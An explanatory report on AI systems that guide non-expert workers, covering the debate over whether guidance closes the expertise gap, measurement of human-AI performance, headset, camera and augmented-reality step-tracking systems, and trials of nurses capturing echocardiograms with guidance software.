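# AI guidance for non-expert workers: tailored instructions and the quality of the work

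## What AI guidance for non-experts is and how its effect is measured

A nurse who has never scanned a heart holds an ultrasound probe to a patient's chest. On a screen, an oval marks the probe's current position and a white arrow marks where it should be. The nurse moves the probe until the two line up, and the software records the picture once it is good enough for a cardiologist to read.

In the simplest form of AI guidance, the AI gives instructions and a non-expert carries out the task. A non-expert is someone without training in the task at hand, who may be very skilled at other work, as nurses are. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested the HeartFocus software with eight nurses new to ultrasound. General chatbots can give similar guidance in office work, such as telling a marketer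 how to analyse a dataset or a salesperson how to fix a script. Some assistants also tailor their instructions, changing the content, detail, timing or form to suit the individual worker.

People already use chatbots for a good deal of work outside their own field. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, a report from OpenAI, sorted a sample of over 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users by the occupation whose tasks they most resembled. Most were generic, such as requests for help with an email. But 16.8% concerned the tasks of an occupation other than the user's, which is 43.5% of all the occupation-specific messages. Among designers and customer-service staff, that share was 75% or more. These counts cover what people ask about, but not whether they wanted instructions or a finished product, or whether the result was any good.

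In delegation, unlike guidance, the AI does the work and the person edits it or passes it on. In full automation, no person is involved between the AI and the result. These distinctions are clear for HeartFocus, because someone has to hold the probe. But even when a person must do the physical work, guidance may be a step towards automation. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes a hypothetical aircraft-maintenance system that uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct uncertified workers so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the repair. In this example, the system's makers eventually want a robot to do the manual work too.

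A chatbot can guide a worker through a task or do the task for them. A marketer might ask how to compare two campaigns and get a list of steps, then ask for the comparison itself and get tables, a chart and a paragraph of conclusions. Whether a session counts as guidance or delegation therefore depends on how the worker used the chatbot. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals the same AI agent and data-analysis task, then rated each session on a five-level scale from the agent working alone to full human involvement. Some participants broke the problem up and steered every step, while others pasted in the brief and accepted the result. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed.

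*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes an experiment in which non-experts who used a chatbot as a sounding board came closer to expert quality. Experts who used it as a ghostwriter did worse because they anchored on its draft.

### The hope and the worry

The MIT labour economist David Autor expressed the best-known version of the hope behind AI guidance in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). He argued that AI can enable more workers to do some of the high-stakes tasks now done by elite experts, such as medical care, legal drafting, writing software and university teaching.

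In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor argues that expertise earns a premium when a task needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380, because almost any controller could do the guard's job and hardly any guard could do the controller's. Computers made information easy to get, but turning it into a decision still took judgement. They therefore made professionals more valuable while taking over rule-following clerical and production work in the middle of the pay scale. AI learns from examples instead of following fixed rules, so it can support judgement in cases that no rule covers. Autor reasons that, with real-time guidance and guardrails, workers with related knowledge could take on part of what doctors or lawyers do.

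Autor's precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an extra master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Their number in the US nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. They are a good example of experts' tasks moving to other workers, but less suited to guidance, because they took on those tasks by earning a degree. Autor describes the thesis as a claim about what is possible, "not a forecast", and applies it to workers with foundational training. A nail gun saves a roofer time but is a hazard to a home hobbyist. Autor's thesis therefore fits the nurse with the probe better than the marketer with the dataset.

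The BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank of the consultancy BCG, cites Autor and concludes from its own experiment that workers using generative AI can approximate expert performance well enough to do tasks that were previously beyond them, though without replacing real experts. Autor has since tested a related question on patent lawyers in a trial registered in 2025 as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Autor, Acemoglu and Johnson also caution that technology that evens out differences in expertise is not unambiguously good for workers, because a skill loses its wage premium when it becomes common, and this would hold even if the guided work were excellent.

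The opposing worry is that AI makes poor work easier to produce. MacLellan (2025) reports in *Fortune* that researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp use the name "workslop" for AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" without moving the task forward. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, the researchers explain that anyone can now quickly produce neat slides, long structured reports, or fluent summaries of academic papers in a field they don't know, and whoever receives them has to interpret, correct or redo the work. Of 1,150 US employees in their survey, 41% could recall a specific instance that had affected their own work, and more than half admitted to having sent some, according to Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI "Workslop"—and How to Stop It* (2026). These figures are self-reported, with no independent check on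 the work, and they don't separate people working outside their field from people being lazy inside it.

Autor and the workslop researchers would both expect AI to make a beginner's work look better. They disagree about whether the work is actually better, which only a comparison can settle.

### Five comparisons

A full study would score the same task done in five ways. Few studies include all five, and each missing one leaves a different question unanswered.

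| Who does the task | What stays unknown without this comparison |
| --- | --- |
| Non-experts, unaided | Whether the AI changed anything; perhaps they could do the task already |
| Non-experts with a manual or web search | Whether the AI adds anything to help that people had before |
| Non-experts with the AI | How real people fare; a strong AI score says little about someone who misreads or ignores it |
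| Trained experts | Whether the improved work is good enough, or has only gone from terrible to poor |
| The AI alone | Whether the person raised or lowered the quality of what the AI could do |

In the HeartFocus trial, experts scanned the same patients as the nurses, but no nurses scanned without the software, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the guidance from that of the nurses' short training. *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany that did include an unaided group. On tasks beyond the apprentices' training, those with ChatGPT scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher than the unaided group. But the unaided group had no internet access, because apprentices sit their examinations that way, so an ordinary web search may have produced some of the same gain.

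For a hands-on task, a comparison with the AI working alone may not be possible, since software like HeartFocus can't move the ultrasound probe itself. For written work, researchers can easily make the comparison by giving the chatbot the task and grading its output.

### The share of the gap closed

The scores of unaided non-experts (the unaided baseline) and of trained specialists (the expert benchmark) make it possible to express the AI's effect as one number:

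share of the gap closed = (assisted score − unaided score) / (expert score − unaided score)

If non-experts score 40 out of 100 unaided and 70 with the AI, and experts score 90, the AI has closed 30 points of the 50-point gap, or 60%.

The percentage of the gap closed is easy to misread. If the same hypothetical people score 55 with a web search, the AI contributes 15 of the remaining 35 points, or about 43%. When beginners start close to experts, say at 80 against 85, a one-point error in the assisted score changes the result by 20 percentage points. Averages also hide the spread. An assisted average of 70 can mean that everyone scored 70, or that two thirds scored 90 and the rest scored 30, a difference that would matter a great deal to a hospital.

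Now suppose the AI alone scores 85 on the task. The non-experts have still closed 60% of the gap, but their involvement has lowered the quality by 15 points, so on quality alone it would have been better to use the AI's output unchanged.

People working with AI can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a judgement task on which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It used AI agents to collect and pool 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI. It reports effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized effect. Only 171 of the results came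 from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two did better alone. Results varied so much between studies that neither average predicts much about a particular job.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts an earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI. Where people outperformed the AI, people working with the AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In the newer data, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI improved people's own performance most where the AI was the stronger party. A non-expert should therefore expect to do much better with AI than unaided, but often worse than the AI alone. This pattern is a correlation across studies, though, and the tasks differ in many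 other ways.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with an AI than alone, and they gained even on items that the AI could not solve by itself. Synergy there means improvement over the person alone, and doesn't require outperforming the AI as well. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, people gained nothing on the items it got wrong. I tentatively take this as a reason to distinguish a conversation from an instruction alone when predicting what a person can add.

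Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, use the two comparisons, with the person alone and with the AI alone, to decide whether a person and an AI should keep working together. T is the pair's score on a task, Y_H is the person's score alone and Y_A is the AI's score alone. The average gains are Δ_H = E[T − Y_H] and Δ_A = E[T − Y_A], where E is the average over tasks. The pair is worth keeping only if each gain exceeds a margin δ chosen for that comparison. The number of tasks needed to show that a gain exceeds its margin grows with the gain's variance divided by (Δ − δ)², so halving the distance to the margin takes four times as many tasks. In all six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, assisted clinicians scored higher than unaided clinicians but lower than the model alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, the pair scored higher than either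 the person or the AI alone.

### Finished, polished, correct, understood

All these formulas start from a score, but a score can measure different things: whether the worker handed in every part the brief asks for, whether the work looks complete to a reader who doesn't check it, whether it is correct, or whether the worker understands it.

The study by Ma and colleagues separates these. Its 20 participants, all from one large technology company, had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a firm. The dataset had no record of who had left, which participants were told in the brief, so they had to construct a stand-in label and predict that instead. By default, the AI agent built the label from the same variables it then used as predictors, so the model was in effect predicting the label's own definition. The reported accuracy of about 0.90 or more was therefore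 meaningless. Of the 15 submissions that contained a trained model, 11 had this flaw.

Graders scored completeness and validity separately, and the researchers tested each participant's understanding afterwards. On average, participants with little data-science expertise handed in work that was 14.6% more complete than the experts'. Their work was somewhat less valid (50% against 59%), and they understood far less of it (22% against 51%). Two designers produced fully complete work but scored zero on understanding. They had not realised that the label was missing and could not explain how their model worked.

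The sample is small, and three of the eight experts also scored zero on understanding. Job applicants originally had several days for the task, so the time limit may explain part of the trade-off between finishing and understanding. Brosch and colleagues found no such trade-off in the much larger German experiment. Apprentices with ChatGPT were more likely to submit an answer, scored higher, and did no worse on comprehension questions that they answered without AI straight after each task. However, those questions covered the underlying material, while Ma and colleagues asked people to explain what they had just made.

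### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following AI instructions, or accepting AI output, that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI help that is right.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses nearly the same pair of definitions. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1997 typology of automation by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about misuse and disuse. Both terms describe what people do, which can differ from how they feel about the AI. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants who trusted AI more were much more confident in their output, but graders did not rate that output any higher.

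Under-reliance gets less attention, but it also lowers the quality of the work. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with an AI assistant scored below the best models working alone, and the chat transcripts contained many sound AI recommendations that the physicians had left out of their answers. If they had included every recommendation the assistant gave them, their answers would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and the assistant's own.

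*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of catching AI errors must also count how often people leave correct output alone. Suppose an assistant gives 100 instructions and 10 are wrong. A worker who refuses all of them catches every error but also rejects 90 good instructions, while a worker who follows all of them uses the 90 good ones but makes 10 mistakes.

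## How an assistant turns a procedure into live instructions

A nurse using HeartFocus repeats one kind of action, moving the probe towards an arrow, but most hands-on work is a series of different steps. To guide someone through it, an assistant needs a copy of the procedure, a way to tell which step the worker has reached, and a way to give the next instruction while the worker's hands are busy.

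*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a headset assistant built at the University of Michigan. It guides people through making tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and through applying a tourniquet, a tight band that stops bleeding from a limb. The user wears a HoloLens 2, an augmented-reality headset that overlays graphics on the real scene, and hears instructions read aloud. Separate programs handle seeing, listening, speaking and timing, and a central program, the Conductor, coordinates them.

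### The stored procedure

When the user names a task, the Conductor fetches it from a library and builds a task graph, a set of steps joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that A must come before B. In a graph for tea, boiling the water and putting the bag in the cup might both point to pouring, with no arrow between them because their order doesn't matter. A numbered list would put those two steps in a fixed order, and an assistant that followed it would wrongly flag a worker who did them in the other order.

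Somebody has to write each graph, but for a manufactured product much of the information already exists in the design. D'Souza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models*, propose building the graph from the product's CAD (computer-aided design) model. Their software stores the parts, their quantities and materials, the tightening torque of the fasteners, and the constraints between parts. It then works out an order by topological sorting:

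1. Find every part that has no unplaced part required before it.
2. Put one of these parts next in the order and remove it from the graph.
3. Repeat until no parts remain.

If several parts could come next, the software flags the choice for a human reviewer. If the arrows run in a circle, no order can satisfy them all, and the software reports the inconsistency. The demonstration used a motor assembly with six parts, which had only one possible order: base plate, motor bracket, motor, four bolts, shaft coupler, cover plate.

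The demonstrated system is still far from being able to read every design file. D'Souza and colleagues used an example that comes with the software and already includes the constraints. From a real file, the current version would extract the parts' names, their rough dimensions and which part contains which, but not how the parts join. It also doesn't check whether other parts would block a part from reaching its place.

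A language model can also write the procedure when the user asks for it. *Guided Reality* (Zhao, Do and colleagues, 2025) presents an iPad app in which the user points the camera at a machine and types a question, such as how to reset a 3D printer. GPT-4o then lists the steps, the part each step involves and the kind of picture to show. The written instructions were correct for 96 of 100 steps across 15 tasks. But the steps can change each time the model writes them, and two of the four instructors who tried the app wanted to enter their own text.

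### Seeing the hands and the parts

The assistant next has to connect the graph to what the worker is doing. The Michigan agent uses the current step to guide its analysis of the headset's camera view, which saves computing power. Bellos and colleagues tried two ways of recognising steps. The first needs no training on the task. An object detector picks out regions of the image, a captioning model describes each region, and a language model matches the descriptions to the list of steps. The second is a small image classifier trained on footage of the tasks. The classifier was more accurate, as expected, since its test footage came from the same setting as its training footage, but it needs new labelled footage for every new task.

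A workbench is easier to monitor than a kitchen because the camera and the parts boxes stay in place. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) uses a single camera above a bench at Fraunhofer Italia, a research institute in Bolzano, to follow people assembling a pneumatic piston. One model locates the parts and the two screwdrivers, another tracks points on the worker's hands, and small classifiers check whether parts such as the cylinder covers are the right way up. The researchers also marked regions of the bench in the camera image, including one for each box of parts or tools.

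### Working out which step the worker is on

Both systems use a state machine to turn these observations into a current step. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state only when a specified condition holds. In the Michigan agent, the state machine is the Conductor, which moves along the task graph. Bellos and colleagues say only that its conditions are predefined, whereas Delphin and colleagues specify theirs.

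In the Fraunhofer system, a step begins when the worker reaches into the right box. Motion in that region is poor evidence by itself, because an arm sweeping across the bench also changes the picture there. Hand position is poor evidence by itself too, because the hand tracker has momentary glitches. The software therefore requires both:

trigger = motion in the region AND (hand there for several frames in a row OR hand there for enough of the most recent frames)

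Motion means that more than 1% of the region's pixels differ from a reference picture of the bench. The software discounts this motion when much of the whole image is moving, unless the change in the region itself is strong. The looser hand condition, which counts recent frames, covers moments when the tracker briefly loses the hand. The trigger must last for a short confirmation period, and after it fires, the software ignores new triggers for a short time. Strict settings miss quick movements and loose settings count accidental ones, so the software must be tuned for each new bench.

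Once a step begins, the software records the path of the worker's hand until the step ends. It often infers that a step has ended when the next one begins, since a worker who picks up the next part has presumably put the last one in place. One state machine runs this cycle for each movement. Another tracks the whole procedure and labels each stage as pending, active, passed or failed. Some stages have a fixed order, while others, such as fitting the identical tie rods, can be done in any order.

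To pass a stage, the worker needs the right part, tool and orientation, and a hand path close enough to an expert's. The system measures closeness with dynamic time warping, which compares two movements while allowing for differences in speed. Suppose the expert's hand moves along a line through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, and a worker follows the same path at half speed, through 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. In a sample-by-sample comparison, the worker seems to fall further behind. Warping can match one of the expert's samples to several of the worker's, so identical positions pair up and the total distance is zero. If a worker strays from the path and moves through 0, 1, 5, 3, the best pairing still leaves a distance of 3.

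The software finds the best pairing by building it up from shorter stretches of the two movements:

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the worker's i-th position and the expert's j-th, and D(i, j) is the smallest total distance up to that point. The last value of D covers both whole movements. If it is too large, the stage fails and the worker has to repeat it.

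The system stores one expert recording for each action, so it treats one person's way of moving as correct. A worker who gets the same result in another way, perhaps because they are left-handed, could fail a stage they did properly. Delphin and colleagues did not measure how often the system failed correct work.

### Wording the instruction

The language model in the Michigan agent only rephrases the stored step in natural language and sorts what the wearer says into categories that the other programs can use. The Conductor controls movement from step to step.

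D'Souza and colleagues separate these roles more strictly. For each step, their language model receives a short record and must write one sentence from it. The record for the bolts lists the name M4 Hex Bolt, the quantity 4, the material and a torque of 2.5 newton-metres, and the prompt forbids any fact that isn't in the record. The model's sentence gave the quantity and torque correctly.

The model may not follow its prompt, so the software also applies some simple rules, asks a model to review each sentence, and blocks export of the manual until a human reviewer has resolved every flag. The reviewer is necessary because the rules make mistakes. In the demonstration, a rule that adds a warning to disconnect the power whenever a part's name contains a word like "motor" attached the warning to the motor bracket, which only holds the motor. An unneeded warning does little harm, but the same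 rule would miss an electrical part with an unfamiliar name. D'Souza and colleagues did not test the manual on workers.

### Alerts and timers

If the camera shows a step out of order or a timer passes its limit, the Michigan agent interrupts the wearer and starts a conversation to find out whether something is wrong. This is sensible when the camera-based check may be wrong. The Fraunhofer system instead turns its status display red, gives a reason such as a wrong tool or orientation, and prompts the worker to try again.

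These alerts come after the mistake, which is fine when making tea but not when using glue, where mistakes are hard to undo. *TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that warns people beforehand. It was built for the tangram, a puzzle in which seven flat pieces make up a figure such as a fox. The pieces can go down in any order, so there is no set next step to check a move against. Instead, the software divides the figure into two parts, such as head and body, each of which needs certain kinds of piece. If the head needs one small triangle and already has one, adding another is a mistake.

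A camera tracks the hands and pieces, and one model forecasts the path of the moving piece over roughly the next second. Another model estimates which part of the figure the piece is heading for. If that part has no room for the piece and the estimated probability is at least 55%, the system gives an audible and on-screen warning.

Twenty people each assembled four figures, one under each kind of feedback, with a limit of four minutes per figure.

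| Feedback | Mistakes per figure | Success rate | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.90 | 45% | 194 s |
| Warning after a mistake | 1.95 | 50% | 173 s |
| Warning before a mistake | 0.90 | 70% | 149 s |
| Continuous tone, louder as a mistake becomes more likely | 0.75 | 70% | 170 s |

People made significantly fewer mistakes with early warnings than with late ones. For success and speed, Mokhtar and colleagues report significant differences only between early warnings and no feedback. Participants also rated their workload lowest with early warnings, even though many of the warnings must have been false. In tests on recordings from sessions without early warnings, the system anticipated 77% of mistakes, but only 45% of its warnings were right.

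False alarms could do more harm over a long shift than in a puzzle, where each one takes only a moment's thought. Mokhtar and colleagues cite earlier research in which false alarms made people less willing to comply with warnings.

### Pictures on the machine and pictures of the bench

Speech leaves the hands and eyes free, but it is a poor way to explain where a small lever is. Guided Reality therefore overlays visual instructions on the machine. Depending on the step, the iPad shows a highlighted part, a part in motion, a hand in the right pose, a tool in use or a timer. A vision model finds the relevant part in the camera image, and the iPad's depth sensor locates it in three dimensions, so the overlay stays in place on the machine as the user moves.

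Placing the drawings was harder than writing the text. Only 65 of the 100 steps were fully correct. In 17 the plan was wrong, most often because the model had picked the wrong kind of picture, and in 18 the picture was wrong or in the wrong place. The grading was strict, and some of the failed pictures would still have helped.

Zhao and colleagues then asked 16 people to clean an office printer's scanner and reset a 3D printer, one task with the full visuals and the other with just a static arrow pointing at the relevant part. With the full visuals, error rates fell from 17.14% to 10.42% on the office printer and from 9.8% to 7.7% on the 3D printer, but the tasks took slightly longer (2:42 against 2:32, and 3:33 against 3:32). Everyone followed the same plans, which the researchers had generated in advance, so the comparison measures the effect of the visuals but not of a bad plan. Some drawings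 could also be misread. One participant mistook a drawing of a hooked finger for a pointing one, and pressed and slid a lever before realising it had to be hooked.

Even a good drawing on the machine doesn't show what the finished step should look like. Instruction videos do, but they show someone else's bench, with different tools in different places. *Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stock video with images and clips generated from the worker's own bench. A headset photographs the workspace, an image model produces a picture of the same scene with the step completed, and a video model generates a clip of the movement between the two.

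In Wu and colleagues' tests, the faster models took about 12 seconds to generate an image and 36 to generate a video. Because of this delay, the system works ahead, using its predicted picture of one step's result as the starting point for the next. If a prediction is wrong, the error can carry forward until the system takes a new photograph.

Wu and colleagues tested image and video models on 45 actions from 15 kinds of task and found at least one problem in 67 of 86 images and 82 of 90 videos. In one image, two LEGO pieces sat end to end although the instruction was to stack them, so anyone copying the picture would have built the wrong thing.

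Participants still did better with generated guidance in the main experiment. Each of the 24 participants made a matcha latte, made red-bean mochi, set a table and arranged a bouquet, using generated visuals for two of the tasks and clips from YouTube tutorials for the other two. Two raters, who did not know which guidance each person had used, scored every step against a checklist. The average score was 92.84 out of 100 with generated visuals and 86.62 with the clips.

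Total time was about the same with generated visuals as with the clips. People confirmed that a step was complete about a second sooner with generated visuals, and some said they had compared the goal picture with what was in front of them. In table setting, by contrast, the clips scored higher than generated visuals (90.97 versus 84.03), though the difference was not significant. Wu and colleagues suggest that a place setting follows a convention, so a stock picture already shows what to do and a generated one only adds chances for error.

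Participants noticed something wrong or mismatched in 26 of 48 trials with generated visuals and in 21 of 48 with the clips. A stray object in a picture of one's own bench can be unsettling, and one person went back over earlier steps because a rubber band had appeared in the flower video. Videos also arrived late, especially for quick steps, and were ready at the start of only 5 of the 72 bouquet steps. Six people said that the headset or its graphics sometimes blocked their view, and one could not keep an eye on spilled cornstarch.

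### What the Michigan and Fraunhofer trials found

Bellos and colleagues tested the Michigan agent on 12 students aged 19 to 29. Each did the four tasks three times, once with only the task's name and goal, once with step-by-step instructions on paper, and once with the headset. The order varied between participants so that the researchers could compare first attempts. Annotators judged from video whether each attempt had succeeded and which steps contained errors.

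| Attempt | Guidance | Success | Step error rate | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | None | 20% | 38.75% | 106 s |
| First | Paper | 28.57% | 18.37% | 144 s |
| First | AI headset | 70% | 16.43% | 187 s |
| Later, after paper | None | 50% | 20.09% | 100 s |
| Later, after AI headset | None | 66.67% | 18.45% | 105 s |

On first attempts, people with the headset succeeded far more often than the others, but they took the longest and made almost as many step errors as people with paper instructions. Bellos and colleagues distinguish errors that ruin the whole task from smaller slips within a step, but they don't report the two kinds separately. The headset may have mainly prevented errors that ruin the task, which would explain why success rose so much while step errors barely fell.

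The success rates also rest on very few attempts. The paper gives no counts. Twelve people doing four tasks should give 48 first attempts, or 16 for each kind of guidance, but no whole number out of 16 comes to 70%. The smallest counts that match the reported percentages are 7 of 10 with the headset, 2 of 7 with paper, and 1 of 5 or 2 of 10 unaided. Each percentage therefore probably comes from only seven to ten attempts, although multiples of these counts would also fit. If the real counts are 7 of 10 and 2 of 7, a lead this large over paper would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the headset were no better. Bellos and colleagues call the difference significant but report no statistical test.

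People who had already done a task with the headset later succeeded unaided 66.67% of the time, compared with 20% for unaided first attempts. Some of that improvement must come from repetition, since people who had started with paper also reached 50%. The trial did not measure how long such gains last. It also had no expert group, so we can't tell how much of the gap to expert performance the headset closed. Participants were lukewarm about the agent itself and rated the relevance of its answers 2.67 out of 5, their lowest rating.

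The Fraunhofer trial compared three levels of guidance. Eight employees with no assembly experience assembled and disassembled the piston, for 70 trials in total. With full guidance, the screen highlighted the box to reach into, showed how to place the part, and played a looping video of an expert beside written instructions. Partial guidance was a table of instructions and results. With "no guidance", the screen showed only the name of the current stage and whether it had passed or failed, which is more than an unaided worker would have. The researchers assigned these levels rather than matching them to each worker's skill.

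Delphin and colleagues found that workers moved best with full guidance. Their motion-quality score, which combines jerkiness, pauses, brief stops and detours and has an average of zero, was 0.27 points lower with partial guidance and 0.42 lower with none. They detected no difference in completion time or in the number of failed stages, which was 11 with full guidance and 9 each with partial and no guidance. The estimate for time is fairly precise. After adjustment for practice and the number of stages, completion times with full guidance and no guidance differed by at most about 11% in either direction.

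Nobody graded the finished pistons, so smoother hand movements don't show that the pistons were better. Five of the eight workers would choose full guidance to relearn the task from scratch, but for daily use only one wanted it and four preferred no guidance.

### Where such systems lose track

In the Fraunhofer trial, the software missed the start or end of a step 11 times in 677 recorded stages, and each time someone had to advance it by hand. That rate is low, but it comes from the researchers' own logs of interventions, and they did not measure how often the software detected a step that had not happened. The worst component, the classifier for the piston rod's orientation, was right 28.5% of the time with three possible answers, so guessing would probably have done as well. The classifiers for the front and rear covers were right more than 95% of the time.

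Other failures come from what the camera can't see. The worker's hand covers a piece just when its movement matters most, so TanCRAFT assumes that the hidden piece keeps moving at a steady speed. Shiny metal confused the depth sensor at Fraunhofer Italia, so the team relied on the ordinary colour image. Guided Reality can't point to a power button on the back of a machine. It also had trouble telling small, similar parts apart, such as middle C and the other keys on a piano, and it got the direction of rotation wrong in 6 of 20 test steps.

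A general AI model that watches the video could in principle replace the hand-built tracking and work on any task. Early results were poor. *From Instructions to Assistance* (2026) describes a test in which eight open models received a page of an assembly manual and frames from a video and had to determine whether the worker had completed the step. Their accuracy ranged from about 50% to 57%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

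*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a harder job. The models had to follow a video of someone cooking, exercising or handling equipment and speak only when the person needed an instruction or had made an error. The best-balanced model, Gemini 3 Pro, stayed silent when it should have spoken in 22% of the test moments and spoke when it should have stayed silent in another 19%. The models were better at giving the next instruction than at catching mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 33.0 out of 100 when the person needed an instruction, but 20.2 when the person had made an error. In one cooking video, the person was about to use salsa in place of marinara sauce, and most of the models carried on with the recipe. Newer models will probably do better, but Liu and colleagues found little sign that size alone helps. The largest open model they tested mostly avoided false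 alarms by saying less.

Mistakes in tracking also build on each other. Liu and colleagues normally gave each model a correct record of the guidance so far. When they instead gave each model a record of its own earlier guidance, every model did worse. Doubao-Seed-1.8 wrongly stayed silent in 51% of test moments, up from 6%. Real use might go differently, since the people in these recorded videos can't react to advice or ask the assistant what it means.

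Generative Tutorial has the worker confirm each step with a thumbs-up. This prevents the system from misjudging whether a step is complete, but it leaves that judgement to a beginner.

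## Ultrasound scans by nurses who follow an AI

An ultrasound image changes whenever the operator's hand moves, so guidance software can track the operator without a headset or an overhead camera. Researchers have tested this guidance on hundreds of patients, often with an expert scanning the same people, so the results can be compared with expert work more closely than in the kitchen and workbench trials.

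A heart scan, or echocardiogram, is a set of short video clips from standard angles, known as views. Ribs and lungs block the sound, so the operator scans through gaps beside the breastbone (the parasternal window), over the tip of the heart (the apical window) and just below the ribs (the subcostal window). The shape of the chest, the position of the heart and the patient's breathing all affect the scan, which is why Trost and colleagues call each examination unique. Sonographers, the technicians who usually make these scans, complete at least two years of formal education before certification.

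Huh and Park (2026), in *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, describe scanning skill as continuous small adjustments to the probe's position, orientation, pressure and angle. If the operator doesn't capture the right view, no cardiologist or algorithm can recover the missing information. Huh and Park argue that many bedside scans fail at image capture rather than interpretation.

### How the software guides the hand

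Narang, Bae and Hong (2021), in *Utility of a deep-learning algorithm to guide novices to acquire echocardiograms*, explain in detail how one such program, Caption Guidance, works. From the live ultrasound image alone, a neural network estimates:

- how good the image is for diagnosis
- how far the probe is from the best place for the view, in six dimensions (three for its position and three for how it is turned and tilted)
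- which movement of the probe would improve the image

The network learned this from 15 sonographers, who scanned people with different builds and heart conditions. Their scans gave more than five million data points linking the probe's position to the resulting image. Experts added about 500,000 labels that rated the images or suggested corrections. The finished program can choose among 81 corrections.

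Caption Guidance first shows the nurse a diagram of roughly where to put the probe and an example of the target view. A meter on the screen rises as the probe approaches the target, so if sliding the probe outwards raises the meter, the nurse keeps sliding. Once the software recognises something in the image, it adds an instruction, such as to rotate the probe slowly counterclockwise. It updates this guidance ten times a second. HeartFocus shows an oval and an arrow instead, also only after it has detected landmarks in the heart. Both programs therefore give the least direction when the probe is far from the right place.

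The software also records automatically, so a nurse can get a usable clip without knowing what a good image looks like. In Caption Guidance, the meter has a threshold for diagnostic quality. If the nurse holds the image above it for at least two seconds, the program saves a clip of up to four seconds. If two minutes pass without success, it offers to save the best two seconds so far. Narang and colleagues set the threshold to favor precision over recall, so nearly everything the program records automatically should be good, but it fails to record some images that were good enough.

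### The hospital trials

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised Caption Guidance in 2020. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), it was the first authorised software to guide the capture of medical images in real time, and the trial by Narang and colleagues was designed to support that authorisation. In the trial, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then used the software to scan 30 patients each, 240 in all, at two US hospitals. Sonographers scanned the same patients without the software. Five cardiologists judged whether each scan was good enough to answer questions such as whether the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, was enlarged.

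A trial of HeartFocus between November 2023 and August 2024 had almost the same design. Its eight nurses, four in New York and four in Bordeaux, had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients before scanning 30 each. Seven experts (sonographers in New York and cardiologists in Bordeaux) scanned the same 240 patients without guidance. Five other cardiologists reviewed every scan without knowing who had made it, and a scan passed if at least three of them accepted it.

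The table gives the share of scans that were good enough to answer each question.

| Question | Caption Guidance, nurses (Narang and colleagues) | HeartFocus, nurses (Trost and colleagues) | Experts in the HeartFocus trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the left ventricle | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Pumping of the left ventricle | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Fluid around the heart | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
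| Size of the right ventricle | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mitral valve | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Aortic valve | 91.7% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Tricuspid valve | 83.3% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Size of the inferior vena cava | 57.5% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

The first four rows are the questions that both trials named in advance as their main test. The goal was only to show that the true success rate was above 80%. The HeartFocus nurses passed easily, but both they and the experts scored 100%, so the questions were too easy to reveal a difference in skill.

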